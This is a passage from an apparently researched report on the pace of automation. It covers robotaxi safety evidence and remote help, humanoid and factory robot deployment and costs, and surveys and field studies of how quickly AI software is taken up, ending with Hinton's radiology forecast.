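| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than for human drivers | about 11 billion | about 161 million |

The last row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are close to the 275 million required to compare its death rate with that of human drivers, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes crashes that somebody else caused. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't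 change, although Waymo keeps updating its software and only recently began freeway rides.

Early developers needed a large fleet to collect this evidence, but they had to get permission to run one before they had the evidence. California and other states let them start with small fleets without statistical proof, and most of the evidence came afterwards.

### Maps and remote help

Entering a new city also takes preparation. Zoox first sends ordinary cars with human drivers to map the streets and test its system, then brings in its own vehicles. Waymo also relies on detailed maps. A map shows where lanes and traffic lights should be, but roadworks can make it wrong overnight.

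Tesla's cars use cameras instead of laser sensors and do not use detailed maps, which makes them cheaper and should make it easier for the company to enter new cities. But a year after its Austin launch, Tesla was running only about 20 cars without on-board staff. Musk said the company was waiting for a better version of the software. Mapping can therefore explain only part of the delay.

Driverless cars still rely on remote staff. When a Waymo car's software cannot determine what to do, the car can stop and send a request to a remote worker, who answers questions or suggests a path while the software keeps control of the driving. In California this happened 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times per 100 rides or once every 206 miles. Cruise relied on its staff much more when it closed its San Francisco service. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise staff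 intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that the company employed about 1.5 people per car. The two companies may count interventions differently, but that probably does not fully explain a gap of at least fortyfold.

Waymo's rate works out at about 73 requests for help an hour. If each took three minutes, four people could handle the average load. But the average is a poor guide to staffing, because many cars can need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, failed traffic lights caused a surge of requests, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for a response.

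A worse failure occurred in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when about a hundred Apollo Go cars lost their connection to the company's servers and stopped where they were, some on main roads. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that other vehicles ran into the back of stationary cars and that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. A fleet that shares software and a network can fail all at once, unlike human taxi drivers, who have accidents one at a time. China has since drafted a safety standard that requires cars to cope on their own when remote help is unavailable.

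### Permits and costs

A failure by one company can delay its competitors. After the Wuhan incident, China stopped issuing permits for new robotaxis, tests and cities, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. In July, San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that authorisations had resumed. Apollo Go's Wuhan service was still closed 100 days after the incident.

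Zoox built a car without a steering wheel but needed a US federal exemption before it could charge for rides. It received the first such exemption in July 2026. California requires separate permits from its motor vehicle department and its utilities regulator. Texas has looser rules, which is one reason companies have put so many cars there.

Even with a permit, a driverless taxi has to cost less than one with a driver. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that Tesla has begun offering the Cybercab to private buyers for $29,990 plus $299 a month. But the price of the car may matter less than how many rides it gives. Waymo averages about 125 rides per vehicle a week. At that rate, a car would give 32,500 rides in five years, so a purchase price of $100,000 would come to about $3 a ride, compared with 92 cents for a $30,000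 car. With a quarter as many rides, the $100,000 car would come to over $12 a ride.

Pony AI's finance chief, Wang Haojun, argues that lowering only one cost gives little advantage, because an operator also pays for charging, insurance, maintenance, parking, mobile data and remote staff. Pony AI, which also runs driverless trucks, had third-quarter revenue of $44.6 million and an operating loss of $68.7 million.

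### Current safety evidence

The strongest evidence concerns injuries in crashes involving Waymo's cars. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same cities. They adjusted the human rates for the areas where Waymo drives and for unreported injuries. Serious-injury crashes were 85% less common with Waymo, but there were so few that the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%.

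Kusano and his co-authors worked for Waymo, and the study left out freeways. Its benchmark was the average human driver, including those who were drunk, tired or in old cars, so a careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

A study with the insurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024) measured liability claims instead. It found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers would have had. Liability claims mostly reflect crashes for which the insured driver is responsible, so this suggests that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries, as well as being involved in fewer. Waymo employees took part in this study too. In China, Pony AI reports that insuring one of its latest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Insurers lose money if they underestimate risk, so the lower price is some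 evidence of safety, although it may also reflect other things.

Waymo's collision rate in California is also improving. The company reported 201 collisions there in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. These figures include any contact, however minor, so they can't be compared with police statistics for human drivers. The public may still notice more crashes as the service grows. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 even though the rate per mile was falling.

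Much less evidence is available for Tesla. Its Austin cars had 17 known crashes between July 2025 and April 2026, all with a safety monitor on board, but the crash rate can't be calculated without the matching mileage. Tesla had driven a million miles without monitors by September, too few for a firm conclusion. Kalra and Paddock calculated that even with a perfect record, driverless cars would have to travel 3.9 million miles to show that injuries were no more common than with human drivers.

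Crash statistics also omit some of the behaviour that most worries regulators. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in these comparisons. California still judged the cars an "imminent hazard" because people were working behind the cones.

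## Observed deployment: humanoid and factory robots

Robots became common in factories long before driverless cars carried paying passengers. Carmakers introduced robotic arms in the 1960s, and about five million industrial robots now work in factories worldwide. Humanoids are a tiny part of that market, and several developers have delivered far fewer than they promised.

### The five million robots already in factories

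The standard figures on industrial robots come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number in use grew by 9% in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones, 11% more than in 2024. China installed 354,000, or 59% of the total, and the United States overtook Japan for second place with almost 38,500.

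This growth is steady rather than accelerating. The number in use has more than doubled in seven years, an average growth of at least 10% a year, so 9% is slightly below the recent average. The IFR expects yearly installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year after 2026.

Most of these machines are scripted. IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) uses an international definition of an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". A robot can meet that definition without a camera or the ability to make decisions. Of the new robots, 59% move materials or load and unload other machines, and 16% weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*.

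The IFR counts professional service robots separately. Their sales rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

Amazon has the largest fleet of warehouse robots. In July 2025 it announced its millionth robot, 13 years after it bought the robot maker Kiva. Most of the robots are wheeled machines that carry shelves or carts of goods to workers, who pick out the items. Amazon automated the walking while people kept doing most of the grasping, and it designed its warehouses around the machines.

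### What humanoid developers promised and delivered

The IFR counts a robot as humanoid, with or without legs, if it looks like a person and operates autonomously in places designed for people. By this definition, companies sold about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. That is a little over 1% of the number of industrial robots installed that year.

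The table compares public targets for six humanoids with the results so far.

| Robot | Target | Result so far | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Optimus | January 2025: build 10,000 that year | Missed: "several hundred" by January 2026 | Mostly practice and data collection |
| Figure's robots | Early 2025: a path to 100,000 within four years | Not yet due: BMW is still running trials | Loading metal parts for welding, then moving parts into trolleys |
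| Agility's Digit | September 2023: hundreds in a new factory's first year | In paid use at a warehouse in Georgia since 2024 | Moving plastic boxes |
| UBTech's Walker series | Produce 10,000 in 2026 | Sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half | Moving, loading and sorting materials |
| Boston Dynamics' Atlas | January 2026: sort parts at a Hyundai factory from 2028 | Not yet due: no large-scale deployment | Tests and training |
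| 1X's Neo | March 2025: tests in at least a few hundred homes that year | Apparently missed: orders opened in October 2025, for delivery in 2026 | Household chores |

Tesla has raised its production target for Optimus robots even though it missed the earlier one. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* cites supplier reports that Tesla planned to make about 1,000 robots a week by the end of September 2026. In October, Tesla announced only that production had started. Musk now wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That would be about a million a year, 65 times world humanoid production in 2025. iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* says Tesla has not disclosed how many it makes now.

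A rapid rise in robot production might lead to little useful work at first. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that Tesla intends to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to produce training data. Tesla plans to start delivering robots to other companies only at the end of 2027.

UBTech, based in Shenzhen, has published more figures than most developers. It delivered 500 humanoids in 2025, according to Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. The company admitted that its Walker S2 was only 30–50% as productive as a human worker and aimed for 80% by 2027. It sold 921 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). To reach 10,000 for the year, it would have to sell almost ten times as many in the second half. Global Times' *Chinese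 robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that UBTech set up a joint venture in October that aims to sell at least 10,000 humanoids by 2030. That target covers only one of UBTech's sales channels.

Figure's work at BMW's factory in South Carolina is one of the best-documented deployments. In November 2025 Figure reported that its robots had spent 11 months there, run for over 1,250 hours (about 125 ten-hour shifts) and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* describes a later trial in which a Figure robot moves components from containers into trolleys. A BMW logistics executive said in August 2026 that the robots were still slower than people.

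Agility has reported work done as well as robots built, which makes its progress easier to judge. By November 2025, after about 17 months of paid work, Digit had moved 100,000 boxes at the Georgia warehouse. A person moving one box a minute would need 1,667 hours, or about ten months of full-time work.

Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, has set a later deadline for Atlas. *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, on the Bulgarian site Taralej, reports that Boston Dynamics remains unprofitable. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026) adds that the company has shelved plans for a stock market listing.

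Several of these robots can rely on remote control. UBTech uses it alongside vision-language-action models for industrial tasks, according to *Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%* (2026). Boston Dynamics offers it as one way to operate Atlas, and 1X planned to have staff guide Neo through chores it had not learned. Figure and Agility describe their robots' work at BMW and the Georgia warehouse as autonomous. Delivery counts don't show how much of the work robots do without remote control.

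### Who buys humanoids

Shipment figures vary widely, even for the same period.

| Source of the count | Period | Humanoids | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 2025 | about 7,000 | Sales for industrial and professional use |
| Xinhua | 2025 | 14,400 | Shipments by Chinese manufacturers |
| Bank of America | 2025 | about 20,000 | Shipments worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | First half of 2026 | over 22,000 | Shipments worldwide |
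| Chinese industry body | First half of 2026 | over 40,000 | Shipments by Chinese manufacturers |

Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* gives the Xinhua figure, and The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* gives Counterpoint's. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gives the highest count. The IFR excludes consumer and military robots, which explains some of the gap for 2025. The two counts for 2026 differ by almost a factor of two, perhaps because the organisations define humanoids differently.

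Counterpoint's figure was nearly four times as high as a year earlier, so shipments were doubling about every six months. Humanoid production had already been doubling at that rate between 2022 and 2025, so these figures show extremely fast growth but not acceleration.

Counterpoint found that more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to Hindustan Times, leaving fewer than 9,000 for all other uses. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, said that research institutions and companies collecting training data bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025, and that carmakers were testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" in their plants.

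Governments also account for a large part of demand. A Reuters investigation, published in Khaleej Times as *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), reviewed nearly 1,000 Chinese public contracts and found that state bodies spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier and $6 million the year before that.

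One such purchase was an $18 million order from UBTech for a training centre in the southern city of Liuzhou. The centre has more than 100 humanoids, and about a dozen people guide some of them through tasks such as sorting crates and making coffee. A novice trainer may need 300 attempts to record one usable movement, while an experienced trainer may need 50. The centre hopes to sell the recordings to factories, but three employees told Reuters that it has no clear path to profit.

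All of these robots count as shipments, although they sort crates only for practice. Their recordings may help later robots do useful work, but if few buyers want the data, demand for training robots could fall quickly. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer by Counterpoint's count, has proposed a measure of completed work to supplement shipments. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* calls the unit a "Worken". This measure could be more informative than shipments if customers or an independent body checked the results.

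### Why carmakers are scaling back

Car factories seemed a good place to start using humanoids because they are more predictable than homes and still employ many people in final assembly. In March 2026, City News Service's *China Automakers Parlay Smart Car Technologies to Humanoid Robots* reported that BYD aimed to use 20,000 humanoids in its own operations that year. That is almost as many as Counterpoint counted worldwide in the first half of 2026. Xpeng planned to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2026, GAC in 2027 and Changan by 2028.

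By November, carmakers were turning to simpler tasks and to robots that work alongside people, according to *In Depth* (An, Zhai and Ding, 2026), an article for the Chinese business publication Caixin. An AI-generated summary that Caixin publishes with the article gives more detail but is less reliable than the article itself. According to the summary, BMW, Geely, Xiaomi, Changan and GAC removed humanoids from production lines because they were expensive, slow and inaccurate and wore out quickly. It also cites experts who think the technology is three to five years from maturity.

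Conventional robots are often much better machines than humanoids. Geely's head of smart manufacturing, Zhou Jun, says in the summary that a conventional robot able to lift 270 kilograms costs a fraction as much as a humanoid. It also runs for an average of 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, or at least nine years of continuous operation. A humanoid's advantage is flexibility, since a conventional production line needs expensive changes for each new car model.

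Flexibility may not require a human shape. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has called humanoids a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply.

Some companies still report progress. In July, Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) described a Xiaomi humanoid that succeeded 98% of the time at a nut-fitting station, about one percentage point below human workers. At 50 cars an hour and one attempt per car, the robot would fail about once an hour, compared with once every two hours for a person. Xiaomi's robots also sorted console covers and folded bins with 90% success. Galbot's S1 was moving and picking materials at a CATL battery plant, where Galbot said it had directly replaced human labour. An AgiBot machine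 had been working on a battery line at SAIC-GM since March.

These reports are compatible with the retreat if companies are moving robots from difficult assembly jobs to sorting and carrying. Most of these reports come from the companies involved. According to Caixin's summary, Xpeng raised its robot budget from 10 billion to 50 billion yuan, so not every carmaker is cutting back.

### Robots for the home

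Hindustan Times expects robots to start mainly with low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the home. Remote control could let them do some of this work before the software is ready. When 1X opened orders for Neo, at $20,000 or $499 a month, it told buyers that a remote employee might see inside their home while helping with a chore.

Tau Robotics sells cleaning instead of the robot, bringing a humanoid to homes in San Francisco for $60 an hour. The company also benefits from the data it collects, so the price may not reflect the cost of providing the service.

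The robot with the most reported orders provides company rather than doing chores. UBTech (2026) claims 13,361 orders for its U1 series, which starts at 119,800 yuan. These orders are weak evidence that households want a walking robot to do housework, because they are not deliveries and the series includes a partial-body version.

### Lower prices, better hands and longer runs

The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, the second-largest manufacturer, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400 yuan. Part of this fall probably reflects a change in the mix of models sold rather than price cuts, because Unitree introduced a smaller model at 99,000 yuan in 2024. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, described a longer-term fall in prices to Hindustan Times, saying that a machine like one he bought for about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs around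 $50,000.

Hands are also improving. AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink has made more than 15,000 robot hands and says its newest one senses touch over its whole surface. Righetti thinks robot hands still can't match human sensitivity, and Tesla's executives call hands the hardest part of Optimus to design. Durability matters as much as dexterity, because wires that bend with every movement eventually break. The New York robot maker Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bends once a second for 16 hours a day would reach that number in just under a year.

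There is some evidence of longer runs. Xiaomi's robots ran autonomously for three continuous hours in a factory test reported in March. This is an advance on a short clip, but it is less than half of an eight-hour shift.

Repeat orders would be stronger evidence, because a customer who buys more robots after a trial has probably found them useful. UBTech's growing sales don't show how many buyers were returning customers. By September, the investment bank Jefferies had seen no clear sign of large orders from outside customers for carmakers' robots, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *चीन की ईवी कंपनियों का रोबोटों पर बड़ा दांव* (2026). Unitree's founder said large-scale commercial use could take several more years.

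### The cost of a useful hour

A low purchase price does not make a robot cheap if it works slowly or needs constant attention. A simple formula combines these costs:

cost per useful hour = (P/H + m + w/k) / s

P is the robot's price, H is the number of hours it works before it wears out, and m is the hourly cost of maintenance. A supervisor earns w an hour and looks after k robots. The robot's output is s times a human worker's, and a useful hour is the amount of work a person does in an hour.

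Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for three years. The purchase price works out to $4.17 an hour. Maintenance at 10% of the price each year adds $1.25, and a $30-an-hour supervisor shared among five robots adds $6, for a total of $11.42 an hour. If the robot is 40% as productive as a person, the middle of UBTech's range, the work a person does in an hour costs about $29 when the robot does it. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

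| Assumption | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $29 |
| The price falls to $25,000 | $22 |
| Output rises to 80% of a person's | $14 |
| Output is only 20% of a person's | $57 |
| One supervisor looks after 20 robots | $17 |
| Each robot needs its own supervisor | $89 |
| The robot wears out after one year | $49 |

Halving the price saves much less than doubling the robot's output, because a slow robot also wastes the supervisor's time. The 20% case is realistic for some current robots. TV Azteca's *Hacen Kung-fu pero fallan en las fábricas*, which draws on the Reuters investigation, reports that humanoids work at about 20% of a human worker's speed. The assumed life of three years, or 12,000 working hours, may be too long, since Figure reported 1,250 hours at BMW. The calculation also leaves out installation, financing and the cost of damaged goods.

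Under the original assumptions, the robot would cost about as much as a worker who costs an employer $30 an hour. But if workers and supervisors both cost $7 an hour, a useful hour from the robot would cost $17. Reaching UBTech's 80% target would reduce that to about $8.50, still more than the worker. If the robot's price also halved, the cost would fall to about $5. This may help explain why Chinese carmakers can lose interest in today's robots while continuing to invest in future ones.

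Robots could become profitable sooner in dangerous work. China's State Grid plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs for maintenance and inspections, and state media claim that each will save $74,000 to $119,000 a year in labour costs. Replacing a $7-an-hour worker for every hour of the year would save about $61,000, before subtracting the cost of the robot. The claim is plausible only if each robot replaces several workers or much better-paid ones, such as specialists who repair live power lines.

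## Surveys and field studies: how fast AI software is taken up

AI software should spread much faster than robots, because a company can start using a chatbot the day it decides to but has to wait for someone to build a humanoid. By some measures it does spread faster. ChatGPT gained 1.2 billion weekly users in under four years. Yet by May 2026, at most a fifth of US firms used AI in any part of their business.

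These figures measure different things. Access means that a person or firm could use a tool, and use means that they did so at least once in a given period. Intensity is how much work they use the tool for, and the effect on output is how much more they produce with it. A firm can buy licences that nobody uses, and employees can use a tool all day without the firm selling more.

### ChatGPT's users and the AI companies' revenue

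In most countries, ChatGPT is free to anyone with an internet connection, so its user count mainly measures use. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, collects the totals OpenAI has announced since 2023.

| Period | Weekly users | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 to 200 million | 9 months |
| August 2024 to February 2025 | 200 to 400 million | 6 months |
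| February to October 2025 | 400 to 800 million | 8 months |
| October 2025 to autumn 2026 | 800 million to 1.2 billion | about 20 months |

ChatGPT's user growth sped up in the winter of 2024–25 and has since slowed sharply. Some slowdown was inevitable, because about one person in seven worldwide now uses ChatGPT every week. But PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information, puts the billionth weekly user seven months later than OpenAI had projected. It links the slowdown in late 2025 to a backlash against GPT-5 and to competition.

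Counts of weekly users don't measure how heavily people use AI, since one user may ask a single question and another may hand over a day's work. Revenue is a better measure because heavy users usually pay more. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, increased its revenue fivefold between January and August 2025, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. At that rate, revenue doubles about every three months. PYMNTS reports that by July 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and that business customers supplied 40% of OpenAI's revenue.

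Todd's figures showed that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies has accelerated, though perhaps mainly because Anthropic's share of the total has grown. Even so, customers' total spending on AI is growing at an increasing rate, while the number of ChatGPT users is growing more slowly than before.

### Why the Census figures jumped in November 2025

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. Until November 2025 it asked about using AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any business function". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that measured adoption nearly doubled to 18% when the question changed. Ramp sells software to businesses, but the Bureau's own figures show the same level.

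A firm that used AI only to answer customers' emails could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* treats the change in the question as a natural experiment, since measured adoption had risen gradually before it and jumped immediately after. Joining the two series would make it look as if almost as many firms took up AI in a few weeks as in all the years before. Doubling the old figures wouldn't make them comparable with the new ones, because AI use in production and in office work may have grown at different rates.

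Comparisons within one version of the question are still valid. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Even a rise from 17% to 20% over that period would imply a doubling time of almost two years. Half a year of data is too little to show whether adoption by firms is speeding up.

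Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. A Federal Reserve note (2026) compares their plans with their later use. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. For the first half of 2026, firms' plans implied that a little over 20% would use AI, close to the highest share recorded by May.

The low overall share partly reflects the large number of very small businesses. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI, and adoption grew only among firms with 20 or more employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that firms using AI made up 18% of all firms but employed 32% of workers. Not all of those workers use AI, so the 32% figure doesn't measure how intensively firms use it.

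### More agents, but no more reports of higher earnings

More large companies are moving beyond trials of AI. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling AI agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. In the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, eight in ten respondents say that AI has improved their own productivity.

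Agents are still rare in any one department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* puts the share scaling them at 12% in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

ITPro reported that 37% of respondents saw any effect of AI on their company's earnings, the same share as a year before. IT Brief UK gave the 2025 figure as 39%. The survey had 1,719 responses, so sampling error alone could explain a two-point difference, and neither outlet's figures show an increase.

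The answers are opinions, not figures from company accounts, and few respondents can know what their company would have earned without AI. Earnings may also lag behind use, since companies pay for software and training before they benefit. Still, if the gains that individuals report were fully reaching company profits, the share of companies reporting higher profits from AI should have risen as agents spread.

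### METR's trial with experienced programmers

One reason for the gap is that people misjudge how much AI helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They studied 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours on average. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers described the tasks before the flip, they could not make AI look better by splitting the same work into more pieces.

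The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Economics specialists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning specialists 38%.

The result comes from an unusual setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers already knew the projects very well, but fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues found that many of the likely causes of the result were specific to such conditions, and they warn against generalizing to other work or later models.

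METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. METR (2026) published the first estimates in February.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| New trial, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New trial, 47 other developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

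METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, which removed the tasks where AI might help most. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining.

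The slowdown METR measured in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of today's tools. But the developers' estimates differed from METR's measurements by about 40 percentage points, which is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which the company merges once it passes review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

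The company roughly reached its target after ten months. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

Other things changed at the company over those months, so AI may not explain the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that builds up with use. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, since it paid for unlimited use of AI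 tools and encouraged people to experiment.

AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% rise was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed work in large, mature projects, although the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages.

The company's average spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output rose about 1.7-fold over the same period, so the company spent over ten times as much on the tool for each pull request. The spending is still small compared with an engineer's salary, but it shows that intensity of use can grow much faster than the effect on output.

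### Where the gain is lost between code and product

The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and automated review filled much of the gap. The company did not later undo a larger share of its changes, which is some reassurance about quality, though He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

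*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced the same loss through later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

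| Measure of work | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 17-fold rise in lines of code mostly shows why line counts are a poor measure of output, since AI can write long code that does no more than short code. A release, which is a version that developers have packaged for others to use, needs testing, decisions and coordination as well as code.

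Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human effort at the next stage. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where zero would mean that it cannot make up for it at all. Suppose, for illustration, that one stage combines code c and human effort h with equal weights, and that both start at 1:

output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25 (1 − 1/0.25 = −3). Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output. The full model has several such stages in a row, so the gain shrinks at each one.

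Some of the remaining gain disappears after release. Developers have put more new apps into the main app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased. Either the additional apps are poor or they are hard to find. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where a shortage of customers matters less. It also counts releases but not their size, so 30% could understate the gain if each release now contains more.

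Choosing different work can also make AI look more useful than it is. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, although the project hardly needed one. The sample was not representative, and METR suspects that even the estimates of increased value are too high.

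Of the four measures, only intensity shows good evidence of acceleration, mainly in the AI companies' combined revenue. Growth in ChatGPT use has slowed, and access to chatbots was already wide. The effect on output is growing. In the GitHub study, autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. But nobody has measured the effect consistently for long enough to tell whether its growth is accelerating. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. They expected 2.5-fold a year later, which would be slower growth.

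### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

AI in radiology has a much longer record than coding agents. Radiologists interpret X-rays and other digital scans, and researchers can check software's answers against known diagnoses. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though in the longer quotation given by Inside Story he added that it might take ten.

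*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the United States has about 10% more radiologists than it had ten years earlier. They earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a slightly older figure of $520,000, 48% above the 2015 average. Prices rose by roughly a third over that decade, so the real increase was closer to a tenth. Radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

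Hinton was more accurate about the software. In 2017 the model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared over 700 AI models for radiology. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis, which is a better defense of his technical prediction than of his advice to stop training people.

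Most AI tools for radiology look for a single condition in a single type of image, such as lung nodules on a chest scan, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover a radiologist's normal day's work. Their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans were not in the training data.

Rare diseases cause a further problem, according to Knowable Magazine, because most alarms can be false and someone has to check them all. Suppose a tool detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, 10,000 scans will produce nine correct alarms and about 500 false ones.

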